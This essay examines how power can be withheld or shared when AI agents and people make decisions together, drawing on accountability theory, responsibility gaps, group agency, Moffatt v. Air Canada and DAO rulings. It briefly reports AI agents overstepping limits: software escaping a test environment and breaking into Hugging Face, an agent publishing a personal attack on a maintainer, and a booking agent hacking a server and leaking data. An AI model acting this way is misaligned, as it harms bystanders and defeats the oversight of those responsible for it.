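# Withholding and sharing power when it is held by mixed structures of humans and AI agents

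## What it means to withhold or share power, and why it matters who holds it

Proposals against concentrated power involve either withholding power or sharing it. People withhold power when they decline to grant it, refuse to cooperate with its use, or take it back. They share it when they divide decisions, vetoes, ownership or access to capabilities among parties who can act independently of one another. Both kinds of proposal usually assume a holder whom others can name, refuse, remove or force to share. That assumption is harder to make about a hybrid structure, which is an organisation, or a set of linked organisations, whose decisions result from people and AI agents acting on one another's outputs. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments.

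In a hypothetical benefits agency, a model flags suspicious claims, an AI agent drafts a decision on each flagged claim, and clerks approve the drafts in batches. An outside contractor sets the threshold above which the model flags a claim. If a claimant loses her payment, it is hard to say who made that decision. The contractor has never seen her file, the clerk approved the draft on her claim along with a screenful of others, and the director who bought the system has never heard of her.

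*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports that organisations already use agents built on large language models to process documents, answer customers, search internal knowledge and write production code. The agents do best in software, where a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, and struggle in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the result. Decisions about benefits look more like law, so the agency in the example is handing over the kind of work agents struggle with.

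### Six ways to keep power from concentrating

The simplest way to withhold power is not to grant it. The agency could decline to buy the system, or buy one that cannot end payments. This requires a party that asks for the power at a particular moment and can be refused, as in a public tender. But much of the power in the example was never requested in this way. Nobody gave the drafting agent authority to end payments. It came close to having that authority as the clerks stopped reading every draft.

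People who refuse to cooperate, by contrast, hardly need to know who is in charge, so long as whoever is in charge needs them. The clerks can stop work, or a technician can refuse to connect the agent to the payment system. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe how much public administration has depended on people being able to refuse. Max Weber's ideal official carries out an order as though he agreed with it, but real officials differ in moral outlook, which leaves room for whistle-blowing and for questioning instructions. Schmitz and Bryson warn that introducing AI without preserving that diversity could seriously weaken a bureaucracy's ability to resist extreme policies, even ones that arrive through legitimate channels.

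Taking power back requires that someone can cut the authority off, for example by terminating a contract, revoking a login or dismissing an official. The agency must also be able to function without what it cuts off, or a termination clause is of little use. Schmitz and Bryson point out that an AI system could be used to blackmail a government that depends on it, and that the system's provider may go bankrupt or lose interest.

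The forms of sharing power have similar requirements. Dividing vetoes means that a second party must consent before the payment stops, so the process has to wait for that consent and the holder must be unable to bypass it. Batch approval is formally a veto of this kind, but it is hardly one in practice if drafts arrive faster than a clerk can read them. Giving others seats or ownership, such as a place for claimants on the agency's board, requires a named body that actually makes the decisions. A seat does little for claimants if the number that matters is in the contractor's settings.

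Spreading access to capabilities depends less on how the structure is organized internally. Advisers to claimants could use the same model, or a comparable one, to contest a decision without knowing who made it. But this still requires whoever controls the model to give them access or lose exclusive control of it. Wider access also need not be equal. Lazar (2024) observes in *Automatic Authorities* that AI mostly adds to the abilities of people who already have advantages, though he allows that language models might help those who cannot afford professional expertise.

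### Does an AI system hold power or pass it on?

Lazar distinguishes the power to do things from power over people. Spreading capabilities concerns the power to do things, but the claimant objects to power over her. On his account, A has power over B when A can significantly affect B's interests, options, or beliefs and desires. He measures this power by degree (how much A can do to B), scope (how much of B's life it reaches) and concentration (how many people A has power over).

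The contractor stands out on concentration, because a small change in the threshold slightly shifts every claimant's chances. Lazar gives a similar real case. Northpointe sold COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, to American courts. Previously, no individual could influence bail decisions across several jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts, but Northpointe's chief executive could do so by preferring one understanding of fairness to another.

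Lazar says that software may be only a tool if it merely applies rules that people programmed into it, in which case the power belongs to those who put it in place. But perhaps the system itself exercises power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it runs at a speed and scale that its designers and deployers cannot effectively control. His rough test is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under some other agent's effective control. A system can meet this test without being conscious or morally responsible.

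Lazar's view that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases seems too quick. The companies behind them can retrain or withdraw them, and Lazar describes the refusals built into such models as a way of using the model to govern users, which makes the company the holder of power. His test is also hard to apply when control is divided. The contractor can move the threshold but doesn't see what the drafting agent does with a flag, and the clerks can reject a draft but have no say over the flagging. Each part on its own looks like a tool that transmits somebody's power, but it is much less clear whose power the whole system transmits.

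Lazar argues that good decisions are not enough. Power must also be exercised through the right procedures and by the right people, and he treats these as separate standards. His example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when apps relied on a phone protocol from Google and Apple. Through that protocol, the two companies decided for everyone how to weigh privacy against public health. Even if they weighed the two correctly, public health authorities in democracies should have made that choice. Likewise, even if the claimant was ineligible all along, she may have a grievance if nobody with the authority to stop her payment ever considered her case.

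### Accountability and the problem of many hands

People usually ask who held power as a step towards making somebody answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens deliberately defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because without them the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament acts on it.

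Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability, because the contractor could publish its threshold without anyone having to defend it. Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which concerns past conduct, from control in general, which includes orders and incentives given in advance. Most withholding and sharing of power is control in this broader sense, although the two overlap, since he counts a forum's veto among the consequences an actor may face.

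Suppose the claimant appeals to a tribunal and the agency sends the clerk. He must answer and may face consequences, but he cannot explain why the model flagged her. Madeleine Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone", because he takes the blame for an automated system he had little control over. The contractor could explain the threshold, but it doesn't have to answer to the tribunal unless the law or its contract says so. The tribunal cannot hold the drafting agent to account either. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe et al., 2026) applies Bovens's definition to AI and notes that nobody can sue or imprison such a system or make it feel remorse.

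Part of this trouble is older than AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to assign moral responsibility for it to any of them. Bovens adds that committee members inherit rules they did not write and leave before their own rules take effect, so an organisation's conduct results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

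Bovens sets out four ways around the problem. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everything, make any member answer for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Holding any member liable for the whole is quick but usually unjust. In the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, Bovens distinguishes a director who ordered secret accounts from a statistician who was processing data. He thinks judging each person by their contribution is the most morally adequate approach, but the forum then has to find out who did what.

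Thompson also favours personal responsibility, which he says depends on whether the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome and whether the person acted without ignorance or compulsion. In the later essay *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) considers an excuse officials often give, that if they hadn't done it someone else would have. If the excuse works for one official, it works for each possible replacement, and then no one is responsible. Thompson concludes that the excuse must fail and amends the causal criterion so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Perhaps nobody in the agency caused "wrongful terminations" in general, but one clerk did approve this claimant's draft unread. He concedes that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of everything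 for which its members are individually to blame.

### The responsibility gap

Thompson holds that an argument must be wrong if it concludes that no one is responsible. Matthias had argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this conclusion can be true when learning machines are involved.

He starts from the premise that we hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, an operating manual passes control from maker to user by listing what the machine will do. A user who follows the manual is responsible for the results, and the maker is responsible if the machine departs from it. A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so no manual can list what it will do.

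Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and makes him miss a costly meeting. The lift had adjusted its own settings to the traffic in the building, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the failure. Nor does the failure need to mean the lift was defective, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap because nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. In the problem of many hands, by contrast, several people may each bear some responsibility, but outsiders cannot tell how it is divided.

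The argument depends on how much a person must foresee. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer could have predicted the specific behaviour. Thompson requires only that an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. That standard makes the gap much smaller, because anyone who buys a system for flagging claims can expect it to flag some honest people. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning. The gap remains for errors of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, and how often agents make them is partly an empirical question.

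### Three sources of opacity

Finding out who did what, or what anyone could have foreseen, requires seeing into the structure. People call such structures opaque for at least three reasons.

Secrecy can make it hard to tell who holds power. A contractor may treat its decision threshold as a trade secret, or an agent's operator may hide their identity. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a case in which the open-source agent OpenClaw acted under a made-up human identity and its operator could not be identified. A court with the power to compel disclosure can help reduce such secrecy.

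Full disclosure does not remove complexity. In 2004, Matthias contrasted older expert systems, whose rules an engineer can read and correct, with neural networks, where nobody can look up what is stored or check what is missing. One can only test a network, he wrote, by giving it inputs and observing how it responds. Schmitz and Bryson object to calling AI necessarily opaque, which they say ignores a large literature and established standards on transparency.

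Interaction is the source most particular to hybrid structures. Reid and colleagues describe failures that arise between agents and that no single organisation's controls can reach. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) builds the same limitation into a formal model, in which people and AI systems share an environment and each observes only part of it. In the benefits agency, the contractor might lower the threshold, sending more drafts to the clerks, who approve them faster to keep up. The contractor then reads the rising approvals as evidence that the flags were right and lowers the threshold again. Even if each party disclosed its own records honestly and understood its own software perfectly, nobody would see the loop unless somebody combined the records.

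### Five views

There are five main views of what follows from this. The first is that identifiable people still hold the power, because somebody chose the threshold, the batches and the contract. On this view, apparent gaps in responsibility are often what Dan Davies calls accountability sinks, arrangements that absorb blame so that no one who could change a decision has to answer for it. The second treats the organisation itself as a group agent, which forms judgements and acts on them in ways that can't be reduced to those of its members, and which the law can therefore bind and hold responsible. The third, more pessimistic, is that beyond some point no forum can hold anyone accountable, however hard it tries. The fourth is concerned mainly with dependence, because people can refuse a structure only while it needs their cooperation. The fifth treats much of the problem as an engineering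 and legal task, because designers can build agents whose power people can limit and take back.

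## The view that identifiable people still hold the power

People build and buy every AI agent, give it a login, and pay for the computing it uses. They also choose which files it can open and what it can do without asking. On this view, people therefore still hold the power in a hybrid structure, and if they say that no one made a decision, that is because they set up the structure to work that way.

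In TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear* (2026), an executive at a security company applies this reasoning to recent incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its software had escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The executive argues that people had decided what the software could reach and what would stop it from going further. A company that calls such an event a "misconfiguration" may be admitting negligence.

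Delegating to machines can even make it easier to identify who holds power. Schmitz and Bryson observe that when public bodies automate, discretion tends to move from many front-line officials to a few system designers and data analysts. In the benefits agency, a handful of people at the contractor now determine which claims look suspicious by setting a threshold, a judgment that dozens of clerks used to make.

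The argument shows that somebody is in charge of each part of a structure, but it doesn't follow that somebody is in charge of the whole. The contractor controls the threshold and the clerks control the approvals, but neither controls the loop in which each reacts to the other. A defender of the view can answer that the director joined the two parts and could separate them. That answer works inside one agency, but less well where the agents of several organisations deal with one another and nobody decided to connect them all. The view fits best where one person clearly commands the whole structure, as when a leader uses loyal AI to seize power.

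### The case against legal personhood for AI

If people hold the power, the law should not hold a machine responsible in their place. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Later in 2017, Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed the idea.

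They accept that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person. A legal person is just something with legal rights and duties, and legislatures have already given that status to companies and rivers. Their practical objection is that a duty is worth little if nobody can enforce it, and an electronic person might have no money and nobody to represent it in court. That would give people a good reason to conduct risky business through one.

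They cite the International Tin Council as a warning. A group of states used the Council to try to corner the world tin market. It ran up debts, the price of tin collapsed, and it could not pay its creditors. The English courts would not let the creditors recover the money from the member states. Courts can sometimes look past a company to the people who benefit from it, but they rarely do. If nobody instructs a robot after its release, there may be no one behind it for a court to hold responsible.

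Schmitz and Bryson add that punishment works on people because their dislike of prison or demotion is permanent. A developer can make an AI system respond to penalties, but an operator or an attacker can remove that response just as easily. Some philosophers have proposed deleting misbehaving agents as a form of censure. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this no more attributes responsibility to the agent than swatting a fly attributes it to the fly.

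A law could answer part of this argument by requiring whoever releases an electronic person to fund or insure it, so that victims are compensated. But the people who chose the threshold could keep setting it as before, while anyone who objected would have to deal with the fund instead of with them. *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist's 2026 article in Truthdig, calls this danger "responsibility laundering". Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI systems as persons.

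### Are responsibility gaps as troubling as they look?

Matthias's lift seems to be a counterexample to this view, since people made and installed it but none of them could have prevented what it did. The philosopher Peter Königs grants that such responsibility gaps may exist but argues that they need not worry us much. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne (2025) sets out Königs's argument in order to attack it.

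Königs holds that a gap can plausibly arise only where the harm did not come from carelessness or malice. If an engineer could have done more to foresee or limit the harm, the engineer is to blame, however unpredictably the machine behaved. Careless people can therefore still be blamed, which answers the most obvious worry about gaps, that people will stop trying to prevent harm once nobody can blame them. Huzeyfe Demirtas, whose position Champagne treats as similar, compares harm that happens despite proper care to the case of a soldier who takes every reasonable precaution before shooting an arrow and still kills the wrong person.

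Champagne's main objection is that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, as a calamity is. Königs anticipated this, and would say that there are no gaps if the word "gap" already implies a problem. Champagne also argues that nobody can foresee or limit what a truly autonomous machine does, but he means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, and he says that nobody has yet built such robots. The claim seems too strong even for people. An employer who can't predict which cashier will steal, or when, can still foresee that some will and require two signatures for a refund.

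A harder problem for Königs is that everyone might take reasonable care over their own part. GovTech Singapore's technology chief gives an example in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* (2026). A user tells her agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information. The law of negligence requires people to foresee only the general kind of harm, which usually helps the victim. But even by that standard, it is hard to argue that someone who deploys a booking assistant should have foreseen a cyberattack. It is also hard to tell whether the cause was the user's instruction, a missing safety rule or something in the model's training, and a different party controls each.

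So Königs is probably right that responsibility gaps in which nobody was careless are rarer than the literature suggests. But this helps the victim only if someone can establish who was careless, and the people in charge may prefer that nobody can establish it.

### How opacity can protect the people in charge

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies describes how a complaint to an organisation can have no effect even though no one lies. A review reposted by Today in the Markets recounts his example of an overbooked flight. The airline's rule is that passengers with the fewest frequent-flyer miles lose their seats first. An employee who did not write the rule and cannot change it applies it to a passenger, who complains. Even if the passenger has the chief executive's mobile number, the chief executive can say that she is only following company policy. Everyone's answer is true,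 and the complaint never reaches a point where it could alter the rule. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies's claim that an accountability sink works only if it stops the affected person's reaction from changing how the system operates.

The benefits agency can create the same arrangement with software. When a claimant complains, the clerk points to the draft, which cites a flag whose threshold the clerk has never seen. Fixing this need not be difficult. The agency could count the successful appeals against decisions triggered by each threshold and hold the contractor responsible for the number. If the director knows this and declines to do it, the agency's use of "the system flagged you" as an explanation begins to look like her choice.

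Sinks can also form without any bad intent. The blogger 250bpm compares them to a couple who agree to wash the dishes in alternate weeks. One falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other can truthfully say it isn't their turn. DeLong (2024), reviewing Davies's book, describes sinks as places where no one is to blame because the entire system is at fault. This reading is awkward for the view that identifiable people hold the power. The best reply is that even if nobody was at fault when the dishes first piled up, either partner can change the rota once they notice, and leaving it alone after that is a decision.

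Blame can also land on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. Its cases, according to The Observer, include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact, the nearest human operator in these cases protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. This benefits the people who designed or bought the system, whether or not they intended it.

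Vesa and Tienari (2022), as summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, are more suspicious of intentions. They argue that organisations treat the absence of accountability as a resource, and present AI as objective and independent of human influence so that its outputs appear to be findings that nobody chose. Vesa and Tienari call this rationalised unaccountability. The director does this by telling the claimant that the model is neutral, when somebody chose its threshold and so decided how many honest people the agency may wrongly accuse to catch one cheat.

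It is unclear how common this is. Nguyen and colleagues coded passages from 15 papers and from interviews with 27 AI professionals. In the papers, 27 passages discussed narratives that present AI as inevitable or beyond human control, compared with only four in the interviews. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that practitioners either don't recognise these narratives or take them for granted. Alternatively, scholars may see more strategy than there is. The counts measure how often a topic came up, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

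### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto for $794.98 and later a return flight for $845.38, and applied for the refund within the week. But the chatbot's answer had linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after travel. An Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

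Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity", which he described as "a remarkable submission". News reports often wrongly attribute the first phrase to the airline. Rivers ruled that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

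Rivers reached this result without learning how the chatbot worked, since Air Canada gave him no information about its nature. This supports the claim that someone can be held responsible for a machine even when its inner workings are opaque.

The ruling gives less support to the claim that identifiable *people* hold the power. Rivers held a company liable and never asked which employee had approved the chatbot. The case was also easier than the benefits case, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the promise and a single company owned the website, employed the staff and sold the ticket. The duty of care came from Moffatt's commercial relationship with that company, and the benefits claimant has no such relationship with the contractor that set the threshold.

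### An owner who controls nothing

Suppose a legislature requires the agency to name a person responsible for the drafting agent, and the agency appoints one of its clerks as the "responsible owner". The clerk cannot change the threshold, inspect the model or halt the payments system. The claimant can now blame the clerk, so the people who made the choices are better protected from blame than before. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where a person is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene.

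Schmitz and Bryson reply with a framework for AI in bureaucracies that requires an unbroken line of human accountability. The accountable person must have both discretion and an aversion to punishment. This excludes people in moral crumple zones, who can be punished but lack discretion, and AI systems, which may have wide discretion but no aversion to punishment. The clerk therefore doesn't qualify, but the director does if she can actually change the contract or switch the agent off.

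The requirement also depends on being able to find the person. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the software library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him. The operator stayed unidentified for more than a week, then contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. The case partly fits the view, because the operator chose to exercise little oversight. But the operator had almost nothing to lose from that choice while anonymous. The bioethicist in Truthdig therefore wants every such agent to have a publicly named person who can pause it at any time without penalty and who stays answerable even when it exceeds its permissions. The power to pause helps only if that person notices in time, however, and Nguyen and colleagues judge that the agent went from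 code contribution to published attack too quickly for any human overseer to intervene.

### When the agents are faster than the owner

Schmitz and Bryson's second rule, which concerns this problem, is that people must be able to verify that a system works correctly. Nobody can fairly be blamed or credited for outputs that a human cannot check "within some prespecified range of certainty". They think such checks will remain feasible because people can read both the laws a bureaucracy takes in and the results it produces. For example, an official can check whether a model has correctly marked the disputed points in two documents without understanding the model's internals.

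Suppose, for illustration, that the agency runs 2,000 drafting agents and each produces 30 drafts a day, for a total of 60,000. A clerk who needs five minutes per draft can check 90 in a 7.5-hour day. Checking every draft would take 667 clerks, which would defeat the purpose of buying the agents, but 12 clerks can check a random sample of 1,000. If 2% of all drafts are wrong, the sample will contain about 20 errors, and the director can estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. She can then answer for that rate and for her decision that it was low enough.

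She cannot answer for any particular draft in the same way. At that rate, about 1,200 drafts a day are wrong, and the clerks never see most of them. Rare errors are even harder to catch. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 drafts affects about six claimants a day, but the chance that a day's sample contains it is less than one in ten. After 20 working days the clerks have probably seen an example, but by then the mistake has affected about 120 people.

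Sampling also works only if a clerk can recognise a wrong draft by reading it. Whether a claimant was cheating may depend on facts outside the file, and Schmitz and Bryson themselves warn that many users, including some officials, tend to trust AI outputs indiscriminately. Reading single drafts would not reveal the loop between contractor and clerks either. Each draft could look defensible while the number of people flagged kept rising, so the director would also need someone to watch the totals.

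The reply therefore works only if it changes what the owner answers for. The director can fairly take the blame for running 2,000 agents, for the size of the sample and for how quickly she stops the system when the figures go wrong, because she had discretion over all of these. If she could not tell from any sample or total whether the drafts are right, Schmitz and Bryson's rule implies that the agency should not deploy the agents. But someone has to enforce the rule, and a director under pressure to clear a backlog has a strong reason to break it.

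## The view that the organisation itself can be held and bound

A director who breaks the rule may have retired by the time anyone finds out, but the agency will still have its budget, its contracts and its legal duties. On the second view, forums should therefore direct their demands at the organisation. A court can order the agency to repay a claimant without working out whether the clerk, the director or the contractor was at fault, much as the tribunal in Jake Moffatt's case did with Air Canada.

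The philosophers behind this view think that an organisation can itself be to blame, sometimes even when none of its members is. One can also accept the view without that claim, as a convenient way to get victims paid.

### How an organisation can have judgements of its own

The American philosopher Peter French defended this claim in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He pointed out that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of positions and rules for recognising which acts count as the company's. When a board approves a merger under those rules, the company has a reason for the merger that may not match the motives of any director who voted. A mob has no such structure, so its acts are just the acts of the people in it.

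Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the theory in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as anything that represents how the world is, has goals, and acts to bring the world closer to those goals. An organisation can meet this definition if it combines its members' opinions into judgements consistent enough to act on. Simple voting often fails to produce such judgements, which is their main reason for thinking that a group's judgements are more than the sum of its members'.

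### A payment that most of the panel would refuse

Suppose the benefits agency sends contested claims to a panel of two officials, A and B, and an AI agent, each with one vote. The panel should pay a claimant only if she is eligible and her documents are authentic. On one claim, the members hold these opinions:

| | Eligible? | Documents authentic? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
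| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| AI agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's opinions are consistent. The panel pays if it votes on the two conditions and then applies the rule, but refuses if it votes directly on whether to pay. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The opinions are the same in both cases, so the explanation of why the claimant got her money must also mention the procedure. A tribunal cannot trace the payment to a majority who wanted it, because only A shared the panel's judgment that the money should go out. Yet the payment depended on every member. The panel would have refused without B's yes on eligibility or the agent's yes on the documents, and it needed A's yes on both. By Thompson's causal test, all three contributed to the payment, although B and the agent thought it was wrong. If the documents turn out to be forged, B was right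 about them and still helped to bring about the payment.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can always give consistent and complete answers to connected questions like these while meeting three modest conditions: it must work for any consistent opinions the members hold, give every member equal weight, and settle every question by the same method. A panel that wants to stay consistent has to give up one of these conditions. Voting on the premises gives up the last, because the panel votes on two questions and derives the answer to the third.

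Someone who thinks that identifiable people hold the power can reply that the director chose the procedure. This is a good reply if she knew which claims it would affect when she chose it. More often, she will have chosen or inherited a general rule without any view on this claim. She should then answer for the rule, but it would be strange to say that she decided to pay this claimant.

The example would work equally well with a third official in the agent's place, so the theory extends easily to hybrid structures. Having an agent instead of an official matters more when somebody asks the members to justify their votes, because B can explain what looked wrong with the documents, while the agent's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

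### When an organisation counts as responsible

For List and Pettit, an organisation that has judgements is responsible for them only if it meets three further conditions. It must face a choice between options that differ morally, be able to judge those options and have access to the relevant evidence, and control which option it takes.

The panel has trouble meeting the second condition. It can answer two yes-or-no questions, but it cannot ask whether its procedure is fair or learn that it keeps accepting forgeries. The agency as a whole comes closer to meeting the condition if it collects the results of appeals, discusses them and can change the procedure in response, but an accountability sink blocks this feedback.

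List and Pettit argue that we can hold organisations responsible partly to make them capable of responsibility, as parents do with children. This is their answer to the worry that an agency could escape responsibility by keeping itself ignorant. If courts fine the agency for wrongful terminations, its managers have a reason to start counting them. The argument seems right for an agency whose managers can respond, but it is less convincing for a structure in which nobody has the job of responding.

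The theory also barely covers the loop between the contractor and the agency. Each is plausibly a group agent, but they have no common procedure for forming judgements, so they do not form a third agent that could be held responsible for their effects on each other. A legislature or a contract could create one by setting up a joint body with authority over both the threshold and the approvals.

Within those limits, List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that a suitable organisation bears responsibility that does not reduce to that of its members. He thinks this supports civil and even criminal liability for companies, and that it can close some responsibility gaps where individuals bear too little blame for a harm. This helps with the case that was a problem for Königs's position, in which everybody took reasonable care over their own part. The agency may still be to blame if it could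 have checked how the parts fitted together and did not.

In a later paper, List (2021) compares organisations with AI systems. Both are non-human and can pursue goals and affect the world, and he tentatively suggests that some AI systems could, like companies, qualify as responsible agents. Until then, he argues, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their designers have made them capable of moral judgement or if someone has agreed in advance to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that the first condition is technically too demanding. It also argues that agreements to transfer liability fill the gap in responsibility only where there is already an independent case for holding a group responsible. This second objection has little effect on the view discussed here, because the agency that deploys the AI agent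 is such a group.

Some philosophers doubt that group agents exist. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, that explains cooperation by how individuals align their intentions. Much of the legal case holds even if the sceptics are right, because a court needs the agency to have assets and someone who will carry out the court's orders, whether or not the agency literally has beliefs.

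### How to withhold power from an organisation or share power within it

A legislature can withhold power from an organisation by refusing it a charter, without which it cannot own property or sign contracts in its own name. A regulator can refuse to license a particular activity. Since April 2026, for example, Delaware has barred non-human entities, including AI agents, from holding licences as nurses or physicians, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Banks and investors can withhold capital, and insurers can withhold cover. A court or regulator can also take power back by suspending a licence, forbidding a practice or dissolving the organisation.

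Dissolution is the most severe of these measures and often the hardest to use. Dissolving a benefits agency, for example, would stop every payment it makes, including the correct ones. A court order forbidding the agency to end payments solely because of a flag would be much more precise.

The panel example suggests that outsiders seeking a share of power within an organisation should ask for a say over its procedure as well as a vote. A claimants' representative who only had a vote on each claim could lose repeatedly to whoever decides which questions the panel votes on. Duties to outsiders don't require giving them a place inside the organisation. If the law made the contractor owe claimants a duty of care, a claimant could sue it over a carelessly set threshold.

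### Three rulings on organisations run through code

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, are a good test of this view because some of their founders intended no one to be in charge. A DAO keeps its rules in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run automatically. It has no ordinary management, and Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* (2023) explains that holders of a particular token share the right to govern it. Few DAOs depend on AI, but courts face the same question about them, which is whether there is anyone or anything to hold responsible.

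In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO, the operator of a trading platform. The charges included offering leveraged commodity trades outside a registered exchange and acting as a broker without registration (Mohebbi, Valdez and colleagues, 2023, *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision*). On 8 June 2023, Judge William Orrick held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. The CFTC (2023) reported that he imposed a penalty of $643,542 and permanently banned the DAO from trading and registration. He also ordered the DAO, and any company that hosted its website or registered its domain name, to shut the site down.

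Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) quotes the CFTC calling the decision a wake-up call for anyone who hopes to get around the law by adopting a DAO. But it was a default judgment, given because the defendant did not answer the case, so it carries less weight than a ruling after a full defence. The judge could have the website taken down even if no token holder obeyed him, because identifiable companies hosted it and his order covered them.

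*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) concerned the liability of an organisation's investors as well as that of the organisation itself. Lido collects ether, a cryptocurrency, from individual holders and uses it to help run the Ethereum blockchain in return for rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money and sued. According to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), he claimed that the tokens were unregistered securities and that Lido was a general partnership whose members included the venture capital firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. The defence argued that nobody could sue Lido because it was just software.

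On 18 November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria let the main claims go ahead. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports that he relied mainly on the argument that the investors had "meaningfully participated" in governing Lido. In a general partnership, a creditor can pursue any partner for the whole debt. At this early stage, a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations would be enough if true, so the ruling did not establish that Lido is a partnership.

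The reasoning still matters for hybrid structures. If people run a business together without forming a company, the law may treat them as partners who are personally liable for its debts. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* points out that even someone who only buys a token later could face unlimited liability, and that the solution is to form a proper legal entity. A legislature can therefore withhold limited liability, or grant it in return for capital, records and a registered address.

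Eight days after the Lido ruling, a federal appeals court ruled on US sanctions against Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, which pools many users' funds so that outsiders cannot easily trace who withdrew what. The Treasury had imposed the sanctions in August 2022, alleging more than $7 billion in illicit transactions, some of them by North Korean hackers. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Fifth Circuit held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts are not "property" under the sanctions laws because property must be capable of being owned, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues report in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* explains that the service's sponsors had irrevocably removed anyone's ability to control this code, so nobody could stop others from using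 it.

The court interpreted particular sanctions statutes, which Congress could amend, so its ruling does not show that software can put an organisation beyond the law. BCLP adds that many DAOs keep some control over their services, so the court's reasoning would probably not apply to them. Unlock Blockchain reports that prosecutors also charged two Tornado Cash developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023, and that a third, Alexey Pertsev, received a 64-month prison sentence in May 2024.

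But the case shows a limit to binding organisations. Dissolving an entity or fining its members doesn't change code that nobody can alter. The important decision about such code comes before its release, when somebody can still choose to keep control of it.

### Companies run by AI

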